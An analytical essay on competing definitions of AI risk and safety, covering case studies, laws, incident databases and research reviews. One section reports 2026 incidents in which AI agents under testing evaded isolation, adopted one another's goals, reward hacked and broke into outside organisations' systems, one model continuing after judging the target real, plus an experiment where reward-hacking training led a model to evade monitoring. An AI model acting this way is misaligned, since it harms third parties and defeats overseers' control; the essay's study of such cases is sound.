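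The third case is a system based on IBM's Watson that was meant to advise cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patients' records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. An internal investigation found that it fell short of the "gold standard" of medicine. The project ended before any doctor was confident enough to use it on a real patient.

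Raji and Dobbe add that such a system adapts poorly to new discoveries. In 2018, a new cancer drug went through a fast approval process with results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe present the project's closure as a result of this kind of weakness. The drug can't have caused the closure, because one of the articles they cite had already reported it in 2017.

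A search for flaws in Watson's design would probably have missed the decision to use machine learning for this job. Retraining wouldn't have given the system access to the records or enlarged a sample of four patients. Raji and Dobbe point out that a version of Watson for genetics was more successful, because genetic data are structured and hospitals record them consistently.

They say that reports on such cases hardly ever give a technological malfunction as the cause. They chose their three or four cases because they fitted the categories, so these can't establish how common this is. But the Uber crash shows that investigators can find a real technical fault and still overlook why nobody corrected it.

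### Weapons and face recognition

The operators of the autonomous weapon in case C want to hit their target, whereas nobody at Uber or Tesla wanted a crash. ASTRA excludes the weapon from AI safety because it works as designed.

It is more useful to pair a system requirement with a safety requirement, as Khlaaf does. The system requirement is that the weapon hits the target its operators choose. A safety requirement might forbid it to fire if its sensors detect other people nearby. If the weapon detects a family next door but fires anyway, killing them and destroying the target, it has met the system requirement and broken the safety requirement. Engineers can therefore treat much of the harm from a working weapon as an ordinary safety problem. They can't treat harm to the target this way, because that harm is the weapon's purpose. It is acceptable only if the attack is justified, which no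 test of the weapon can establish.

Face recognition is a less obvious example because improving it seems harmless. New versions have made far fewer mistakes about darker-skinned faces. But suppose police use the software to identify 10,000 people at a demonstration. The old version identifies 6,000 of them correctly and gives 300 the wrong name, while the new version identifies 9,900 correctly and gives 10 the wrong name. The improvement spares 290 people from being misidentified, but another 3,900 lose their anonymity. A developer who measures only errors will record the change as a pure gain.

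Dobbe uses the example of face recognition to show that reliability isn't enough for safety, since malicious operators could use an accurate system to marginalise people reliably. He adds that reliability isn't always necessary either. AI models that forecast the weather for airlines are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

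The misuse-based definition covers Dobbe's malicious operators, but not police who use the software lawfully and as its supplier intended. In that case, the system does what its designers, sellers and operators want, and the only people who object are the protesters, who were not consulted about what it should do.

Raji and Dobbe also count harm from building a system, such as the privacy violations involved in collecting millions of faces to train it. They want affected communities to have a meaningful way to dissent when developers set safety requirements. Consulting more people would change whose intentions the specification reflects, but those people might not agree, since a shopkeeper whose windows were broken at the last demonstration may want the cameras.

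### Harm without a faulty system or a wrongdoer

Some harm is hard to trace to anyone's specification. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who divide AI risk into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where a system misbehaved or a person abused it. They propose adding a structural perspective, which examines how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology.

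The railways of 1914 may have contributed to the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to start the war and make it so large.

AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might feel pressure to attack first in a crisis. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to monopolies, the loss of privacy and unemployment like that in case D.

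Incentives also affect how people build AI, as the pressure on Uber's engineers suggests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If he was right, the specification of the weapon in case C would depend partly on what a rival had built.

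A structural risk can stay at about the same level even if one organisation behaves better. In an invented example, companies A and B share a market for 1,000 self-driving cars. A company that hurries its testing has 4 fatal crashes a year for every 1,000 cars, while a careful company has 1. If only company A becomes careful, its cars arrive late and most of its customers go to company B, which still hurries its testing.

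| | Company A | Company B | Fatal crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 500 cars | 500 cars | 4 |
| Only A is careful | 100 cars | 900 cars | 3.7 |
| Both are careful | 500 cars | 500 cars | 1 |

If each crash kills one person, Company A prevents 0.3 deaths a year by becoming careful on its own, but it loses most of its business. A law that makes both companies careful prevents 3 deaths a year. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend more work on shared rules and institutions, with help from historians and social scientists. They admit that this is much harder between countries, because no authority can impose a rule on all of them.

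### Between accident and misuse

*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) makes a related objection about blame for existential risks ("x-risks"). Krueger expects companies to release dangerous AI recklessly, because they get the benefits while everyone shares the danger. Calling a resulting disaster an accident would suggest that nobody could have predicted it, and calling it misuse would suggest that somebody had wanted it. Krueger thinks neither would be accurate, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

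Several readers replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Others defended the division because newcomers often assume that AI warnings are about villains, and need to hear that a system could do terrible things its makers never wanted. Krueger accepts that this is worth pointing out, but he objects mainly to treating the two categories as if they covered everything.

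Dobbe finds a similar problem in the phrase "unintended harm". He criticises the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for describing malfunctions as a source of harm even when users mean well. Users may not foresee a malfunction, but developers can once they know about it. Dobbe thinks focusing on users' intentions can shift responsibility to the people least able to prevent the harm.

The law has words for the ground between accident and misuse. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists five grades:

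- Intent, which roughly corresponds to misuse.
- Oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect.
- Recklessness, where the person knows that there is a chance of harm.
- Negligence, where the person should have known.
- Accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

These grades fit several of the earlier cases better than "accident" or "misuse" does. The companies in case D know jobs will disappear, which is close to oblique intent. Uber's engineers were reckless if they realised switching off the brake could kill someone, and perhaps negligent if they didn't. The lender in case A might be negligent if it never checked how its model treated farmers. But the grades measure a person's blame, so they don't help much when the danger comes from many people's reasonable decisions.

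### Can anyone test a structural explanation?

Structural explanations have their own weakness, because after almost any disaster somebody can blame competition or pressure from above. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict, and that it remains to be seen how plausible their nuclear scenario is.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* avoids part of this difficulty by treating structure mainly as a perspective on risks of every kind. An analyst can then ask how much incentives mattered in the Uber crash without deciding whether it was an accident or a structural event. The drawback is that it no longer makes sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One of its authors later wrote that failures often come from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that it is unclear what makes a risk "mostly" one of these.

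Structural explanations can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. One reader told Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and readily blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the brake.

Some structural claims are easier to test than others. In the example of the two car companies, the claim depends on how many customers leave company A when it becomes careful. If every customer stayed, its decision alone would reduce crashes from 4 to 2.5 a year, and it would be misleading to say that one company's behaviour hardly mattered. Economists could look for evidence in markets where one firm adopted a costly safety measure before its rivals.

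Nobody can run that kind of comparison for nuclear war. The best available approach may be to break the explanation into steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do this for several routes to catastrophe and warn that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, showing that AI can locate submarines wouldn't show that a government would respond by attacking first.

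### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to complete a difficult cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, independently reviewed the incident. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated despite measures to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

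Explanations of the breach emphasise different causes. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, adopted one another's goals, and engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. Engadget's reporter calls the incident essentially a failure of safeguards. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told TechCentral.ie that researchers had essentially triggered it by setting the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds an organisational cause, reporting OpenAI's admission that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response".

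OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into fictional targets. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

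Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Malicious software from a second model, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 real systems. A third model entered a company's online application. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

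Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, it said that "the models did what their evaluation asked", mostly while mistaken about whether the environment was real. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company still blamed its operational security but also identified two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence against an initial assumption, and the other was a willingness to take harmful actions.

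There are good reasons for this change. Hamit reports that Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's system was probably real but continued the attack. The third model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Both had internet access by mistake, so the mistake can't fully explain why one of them carried on. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models were doing different exercises. However, a configuration error can't account for another incident Anthropic mentions, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had given it internet access on purpose.

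The way developers train these models may be part of the explanation. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic found faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments in which it was training models by rewarding success. The company then deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to attack outside infrastructure and evade monitoring, and it behaved more dangerously than it had before the extra training. The experiment shows that faulty training tasks can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic says there may be other causes.

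In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same configuration error. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried to abandon its task eight times before attacking the outside machine, but had no way to leave.

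These incidents are therefore hard to classify. As in case E, nobody misused the models, but they caused harm by compromising outsiders' data and systems. Whether the incidents fit the design-flaw definition depends on whose intention sets the standard. The people who wrote the exercises wanted the models to break into a target, and the models did. Anthropic wanted them to attack only simulated targets, and by that standard they went wrong. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the event as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first statement.

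Google DeepMind's categories would divide the incidents further. The model that stopped made a mistake because it lacked vital information. Opus 4.7 started with the same false information, but its behaviour looks like misalignment once it judged the company to be real and continued.

The causes also point to different repairs by different people:

| Cause | Possible repair | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
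| The model continues despite signs of harm | Change its training | The model's developer |
| The test has an open internet connection | Isolate the test and check the isolation | The developer and its testing partner |
| The task is impossible and the model can't leave | Let the model report failure and stop | Whoever writes the test |
| Staff miss or misread early warnings | Pass warnings on faster and pause the work | The developer's managers |

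A company that made only the first repair would rely on the model's judgement during tests, which are run partly because nobody knows how far to trust that judgement. If it made only the second, it would prevent many break-ins during tests, but it could still sell a model that behaved recklessly once a customer connected it to the internet.

So far, most of the evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people explain them. The company has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

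## What laws, institutes and incident records count

Anthropic chose to announce that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Whether a company has to report a break-in like that depends on what the law counts as a risk or an incident, and lawmakers define these differently. Most official texts mix the three definitions of AI risk, usually starting from harm and then using cause or intent to decide who has to act.

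### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses all three definitions. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, defines risk as Guide 51 does, by the probability and severity of harm, whatever the cause. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines risk in the same words.

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of such a system to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider has to:

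1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
2. estimate and evaluate the risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale
4. adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The risk that remains has to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

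The first step concerns harm from a system that people use as the provider intended. The lender in case A therefore couldn't escape the duty by saying that its credit model performed as required. The Act also makes it harder for the provider to redefine the requirement later, because the intended purpose includes what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that advertised its model to rural banks would struggle to claim later that it had built the model for salaried city customers.

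The second step includes misuse in Guide 51's broad sense, which doesn't require malice. The Act adds that foreseeable misuse can result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An example might be an agent that submits thousands of slightly altered loan applications to find out which changes raise the credit model's score.

The fourth step mentions only the risks identified in the first, so on its own it would let a provider estimate the risk of misuse and then do nothing about it. But Article 9(5) also requires providers to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, so they probably have to deal with foreseeable misuse too.

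The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Article 9(3) and the remediability heuristic

Article 9(3) introduces the design-flaw definition by limiting all these duties to risks that a provider can do something about. It resembles the heuristic Aggarwal and colleagues use to recognise an AI safety risk, but almost every phrase differs.

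| | Article 9(3) | Remediability heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Which risks the provider has to manage | Which risks are AI safety risks |
| How realistic the remedy must be | The risk "may be reasonably" reduced | The risk "can conceivably" be reduced |
| What the remedy must achieve | Mitigate or eliminate the risk | Mitigate the risk |
| Where the remedy comes from | Development or design of the system | A new version of the AI |
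| Other remedies that count | Adequate technical information | None |

The most important difference is in the first row. A risk that fails the test in Article 9(3) is still a risk under Article 3, but Article 9 doesn't make the provider responsible for it. The Act thus treats what is dangerous and who has to act as separate questions, whereas the heuristic combines them. Separating them would have made unemployment easier to handle in *ASTRA*.

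*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the wording of Article 9(3), including the word "reasonably", to amendments by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's original proposal had required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

European rules on medical devices already used that phrase. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that in 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers consider cost. A revised standard excluded economic considerations, and the organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing a risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

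A provider can always add one more safeguard, so a regulator who enforced the word "conceivably" would probably run into the same problem. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Lawyers still disagree about whether this lets providers weigh the cost.

The reference to technical information also matters, because a warning could greatly reduce harm without a new version of the model. For example, the supplier of the credit model could tell banks that it has tested the model only on people with monthly salaries, and that a loan officer should reread any rejection of a seasonal earner. This is much cheaper than retraining, so a supplier might be tempted to issue only the warning. Article 9(5) discourages this by putting design first and adding other controls for risks that design can't eliminate.

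### What Article 9 leaves to other rules

Article 9 covers only high-risk systems and mainly binds their providers. The Act deals with several other risks elsewhere:

- It bans some practices outright, soon including AI systems for making sexual deepfakes.
- It gives separate duties to deployers, such as a bank that uses a credit model.
- It requires people to be told about certain AI-generated content, including deepfakes.
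- It has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

The Act does not cover weapons made exclusively for military purposes. It also has no chapter on mass unemployment, so the workers in case D have to rely on employment law and social policy.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is closer to one based purely on harm. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because it includes incidents as well as malfunctions, nobody has to find a flaw first. If the credit model's rejections amounted to unlawful discrimination, they could count as a serious incident even if no single rejection looked dramatic.

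### California's thresholds

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is much narrower. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

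- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, a risk therefore has to both reach a threshold of harm and come from a listed cause. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to plan an attack with ordinary explosives that kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough, but the attack involves none of the listed weapons, a human is in charge, and the model hasn't escaped control. Or suppose a model's bad medical advice contributes to one death in each of 200 hospitals. The total is higher, but no single incident reaches the threshold, and bad advice isn't on the list.

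These gaps don't make the law a mistake. Other laws already cover bombings and medical negligence, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A numerical threshold also gives developers more certainty than the word "acceptable" does. But the law's list leaves out most of the dangers of AI.

SB 53 also excludes some risks. Information doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form without using such a model, which is a legal test for uplift. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count either, so the law would not cover a federal weapon that worked as intended, even if it killed many people.

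The duty to report incidents is even narrower. Developers have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights.

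A fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if it fits this description. The agents evaded measures meant to isolate them, but lawyers could dispute whether that was deception and whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

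From 2027, California will publish an anonymised summary of these incidents each year, while the individual reports stay exempt from its public records law. A state department must also review each year whether the law's definition of "frontier model" and its two definitions of a developer are still suitable, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The range of companies the law covers may therefore change more easily than the range of harms.

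Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, noticed a similar narrowness in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Wang compared it with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treats discrimination as a safety problem. A model could satisfy the bill and fail the *Blueprint*, or the reverse. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to work on together without agreeing what it means. That looseness may help governments draft a joint statement, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know if it has broken the law.

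### China's three classes

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, classifies risks mainly by where they arise. The first version, a year earlier, divided them into risks inherent in the technology, such as flaws in algorithms, and risks from its application. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version adds a third class, "derivative" risks, for broader effects on society.

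The inherent risks are close to design flaws, and the derivative risks are close to what Western writers call structural risks. Misuse falls mostly under the application risks. Unlike *ASTRA*, the framework has an obvious category for unemployment, and warns of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework isn't binding but could shape binding standards and regulations. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published it with help from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. It covers nearly 30 risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures, including design measures against misuse. For example, under the framework, developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons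 out of the training data to stop terrorists from learning about them.

A risk listed with a countermeasure isn't necessarily fixable, and some of the framework's pairs are much weaker than others. The framework warns that freely downloadable models could spread defects to products built on them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. It proposes stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

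The framework also shows how much a harm-based approach depends on who decides what is harmful. Sheehan and Singer say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. By that standard, a chatbot that accurately answered a question about a forbidden subject could be a risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably reject that idea of harm, but their definition of AI safety doesn't rule it out.

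### The international report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

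The second edition covers less than the first, published in January 2025, which also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Dobbe notes that the first edition's systemic risks included market concentration in a few companies and the gap in AI research between countries. The second edition focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and is meant to complement other assessments of broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel. That division is sensible, but officials who read only the two editions might conclude that problems left out of the second, such as biased lending, had become less serious in 2026.

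The report notes that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. In the Act, the term refers to large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A terrorist's use of such a model to make a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the Act, but the international report classes it as malicious use. Unemployment is a systemic risk in the report and in *ASTRA*, but it would count under the Act only if someone showed that it came specifically from the most advanced models. Officials using different definitions could therefore agree to spend more on systemic risks while having almost entirely different projects in mind.

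The five test cases show how little the official texts overlap.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: credit model rejects rural borrowers | High-risk system, so Article 9 applies | Not covered | Outside its focus |
| B: user makes a sexual deepfake | Ban on systems for making them, from December 2026 | Not covered | Malicious use |
| C: weapon hits the target it was ordered to hit | Excluded if exclusively military | Excluded if it is lawful federal activity | Not among its categories |
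| D: automation eliminates jobs | No specific duty | Not covered | Systemic risk |
| E: agent breaks into another organisation's computers | Possibly a systemic risk, if the model is advanced enough | Only if it could lead to a catastrophe | Malfunction |

The international report would count Case E as "loss of control" only if there were no clear way to regain control. In early 2026, the report judged that current systems weren't capable of causing such a loss. OpenAI was able to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which is consistent with this judgement, but the attack is hardly reassuring.

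### From safety to security in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute opened in 2023, it planned to evaluate AI's effects on society, including biased outputs.

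The institute's work has remained wider than the misuse-based definition its new name suggests. It has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and it funds outside research on alignment. It also reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August 2026. In Lin, Sun and Shroff's vocabulary, these are safety problems, since no human attacker is involved.

The institute has also continued to study effects on society. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A propagandist could use these methods, but a company could also mislead people by training its chatbot to be convincing, even if no user had malicious intent.

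The government's explicit exclusion of bias seems to have mattered more than the change of name, since research on misaligned agents continued under a title that doesn't obviously include it. The American government also dropped the word "safety" when it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

### Counting risks on paper

The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its researchers extract risks from existing lists and sort each one by which entity causes it, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the repository had grown to 1,612 risks, drawn from 65 earlier classifications.

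The first version, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 classifications.

| Property | Largest groups in the 2024 version |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 51%, humans 34% |
| Intent | Unintentional 37%, intentional 35% |
| Timing | After deployment 65%, before deployment 10% |

The remaining entries were ambiguous or didn't specify the property.

A harm-based definition would keep nearly all of these entries. The misuse-based definition requires a human who intends harm, so it would keep at most the 34% with a human cause (about 264 entries) and drop at least 513. The number of misuse risks could be much lower than 264, because some human-caused risks come from carelessness. Finding that number would require counting the entries that are both human-caused and intentional, since some intentional risks involve an AI system pursuing its own goal.

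It is harder to say which risks the design-flaw definition would drop, because the repository doesn't record whether a new version of a system could reduce the risk. Keeping only the 10% of risks that arise before deployment would miss design flaws that don't hurt anyone until people use the system. Keeping only the 51% that AI causes could include harm done by a working system, and would leave out a human's deepfake even if missing safeguards made it possible. A person would have to read every entry and decide.

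These percentages also don't measure how often the harms occur. If ten authors mention killer robots and one mentions wrongly refused loans, killer robots appear more often in the source lists, however common each harm actually is.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases record events, and in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on definitions for recording them. An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

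The OECD includes use as well as malfunction, so it covers misuse and systems that work as intended. Its "hazard" is closer to a near miss than Guide 51's is. Under Guide 51, a wet hospital floor would be a hazard, while an OECD-style record would probably list an episode in which a patient slipped on the floor and a nurse caught them.

An invented database of 100 entries shows how the definitions affect the count. In the second year, deliberate misuse doubles and everything else stays the same.

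| Type of entry | Year 1 | Year 2 | Design flaw? | Actual harm? | Misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and scams that reasonable safeguards would have stopped | 40 | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scams that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped | 10 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biased or mistaken decisions | 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm from systems working as intended | 10 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
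| Near misses caused by faulty systems | 10 | 10 | Yes | No | No |

Misuse entries rise from 50 to 100 (100%), incidents with actual harm from 90 to 140 (56%), and design flaws from 80 to 120 (50%). A newspaper could report any of these increases as the growth in AI risk. The design-flaw count rises because more people are exploiting the same weaknesses, even though nobody has released a worse system.

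The total also depends on what counts as one incident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, describes grouping all reports of an event under a single number, so that a widely reported failure counts once. Deciding what counts as one event still takes judgement. Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 could be one incident if grouped by the shared configuration error, three if counted by organisation, or more if each of the 15 systems that ran the malicious software counts separately.

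The same paper gives a good reason for not restricting such a database to fixable flaws. In its hypothetical example, a company's risk officer reads about a harmful machine translation error and learns that no technology can yet prevent such errors, but that clearly labelling a text as machine-translated reduces the danger. She would not have found this entry in a database limited to problems with a technical fix.

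*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses records from the OECD's incident monitor up to August 2026, along with safety tests and expert assessments, to argue that real-world pressures from advanced AI are increasing. This combination is more convincing than the incident count alone, because the monitor collects its cases from news reports. Its count can rise because journalists cover AI more, and it misses harms that the news doesn't report.

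### Do definitions shape research?

In arguing for a broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the label "AI safety" influences what people study. Two literature reviews provide some evidence about the field, but less about whether the label has that influence.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined in *AI Safety for Everyone* whether AI safety research is mostly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following up references from 11 influential works. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

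Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrongly labelled data that cause a classifier to fail. Lack of monitoring and badly specified systems came next. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than its public image and continues the older work of making technology reliable.

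Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's choice of search terms affects this conclusion. A search for "robust" will turn up many papers about noise, whether or not their authors consider themselves safety researchers. The search didn't include "fair", "bias" or "misuse", so it could easily have missed a paper on biased lending. The review also left out online forums where researchers discuss existential risk, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge as a limitation. They had to decide roughly what AI safety was before they could count papers on it, so the count can't determine how it should be defined. It does show that peer-reviewed work on AI safety isn't all about extinction.

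In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who works with whom. They narrowed 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442, using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a check with a language model. Of these, about 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

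Roytburg and Miller then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, safety or ethics, and that this was very unlikely to be chance. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

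The 83.1% probably overstates the divide, because the authors' labels came from their papers. Two people who wrote all their papers together would get the same label, even if they had no preference for their own side. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even without such a preference. A fairer test would compare two co-authors by labeling each using only the papers they hadn't written together.

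The result also depends on which side the study put people who work on both subjects. In the network, 51% of authors had used both kinds of keyword. Someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who had only ethics papers, because the shared paper would have given at least one of them a mixed record. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore include at least one person who had used both kinds of keyword.

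Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people hold the two communities together. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. The evidence for some separation is still reasonable, particularly since few papers used both vocabularies.

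Neither study shows that definitions cause the separation. People who study fairness and people who study runaway agents may have trained in different departments, applied to different funders and attended different conferences, and then defined AI safety to match their existing work. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, a new definition might change little unless conferences and funders changed too.

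The renaming in Britain would be a better test. A researcher could classify everything the institute published and compare the work from before and after February 2025, then do the same for an institute that kept "safety" in its name. If work on bias fell only in Britain, the government's decision would be a likely cause. To separate the effect of the new name from the effect of the instructions that came with it, the researcher would also need to check whether work had declined on topics that the government hadn't mentioned but that sounded less like security.
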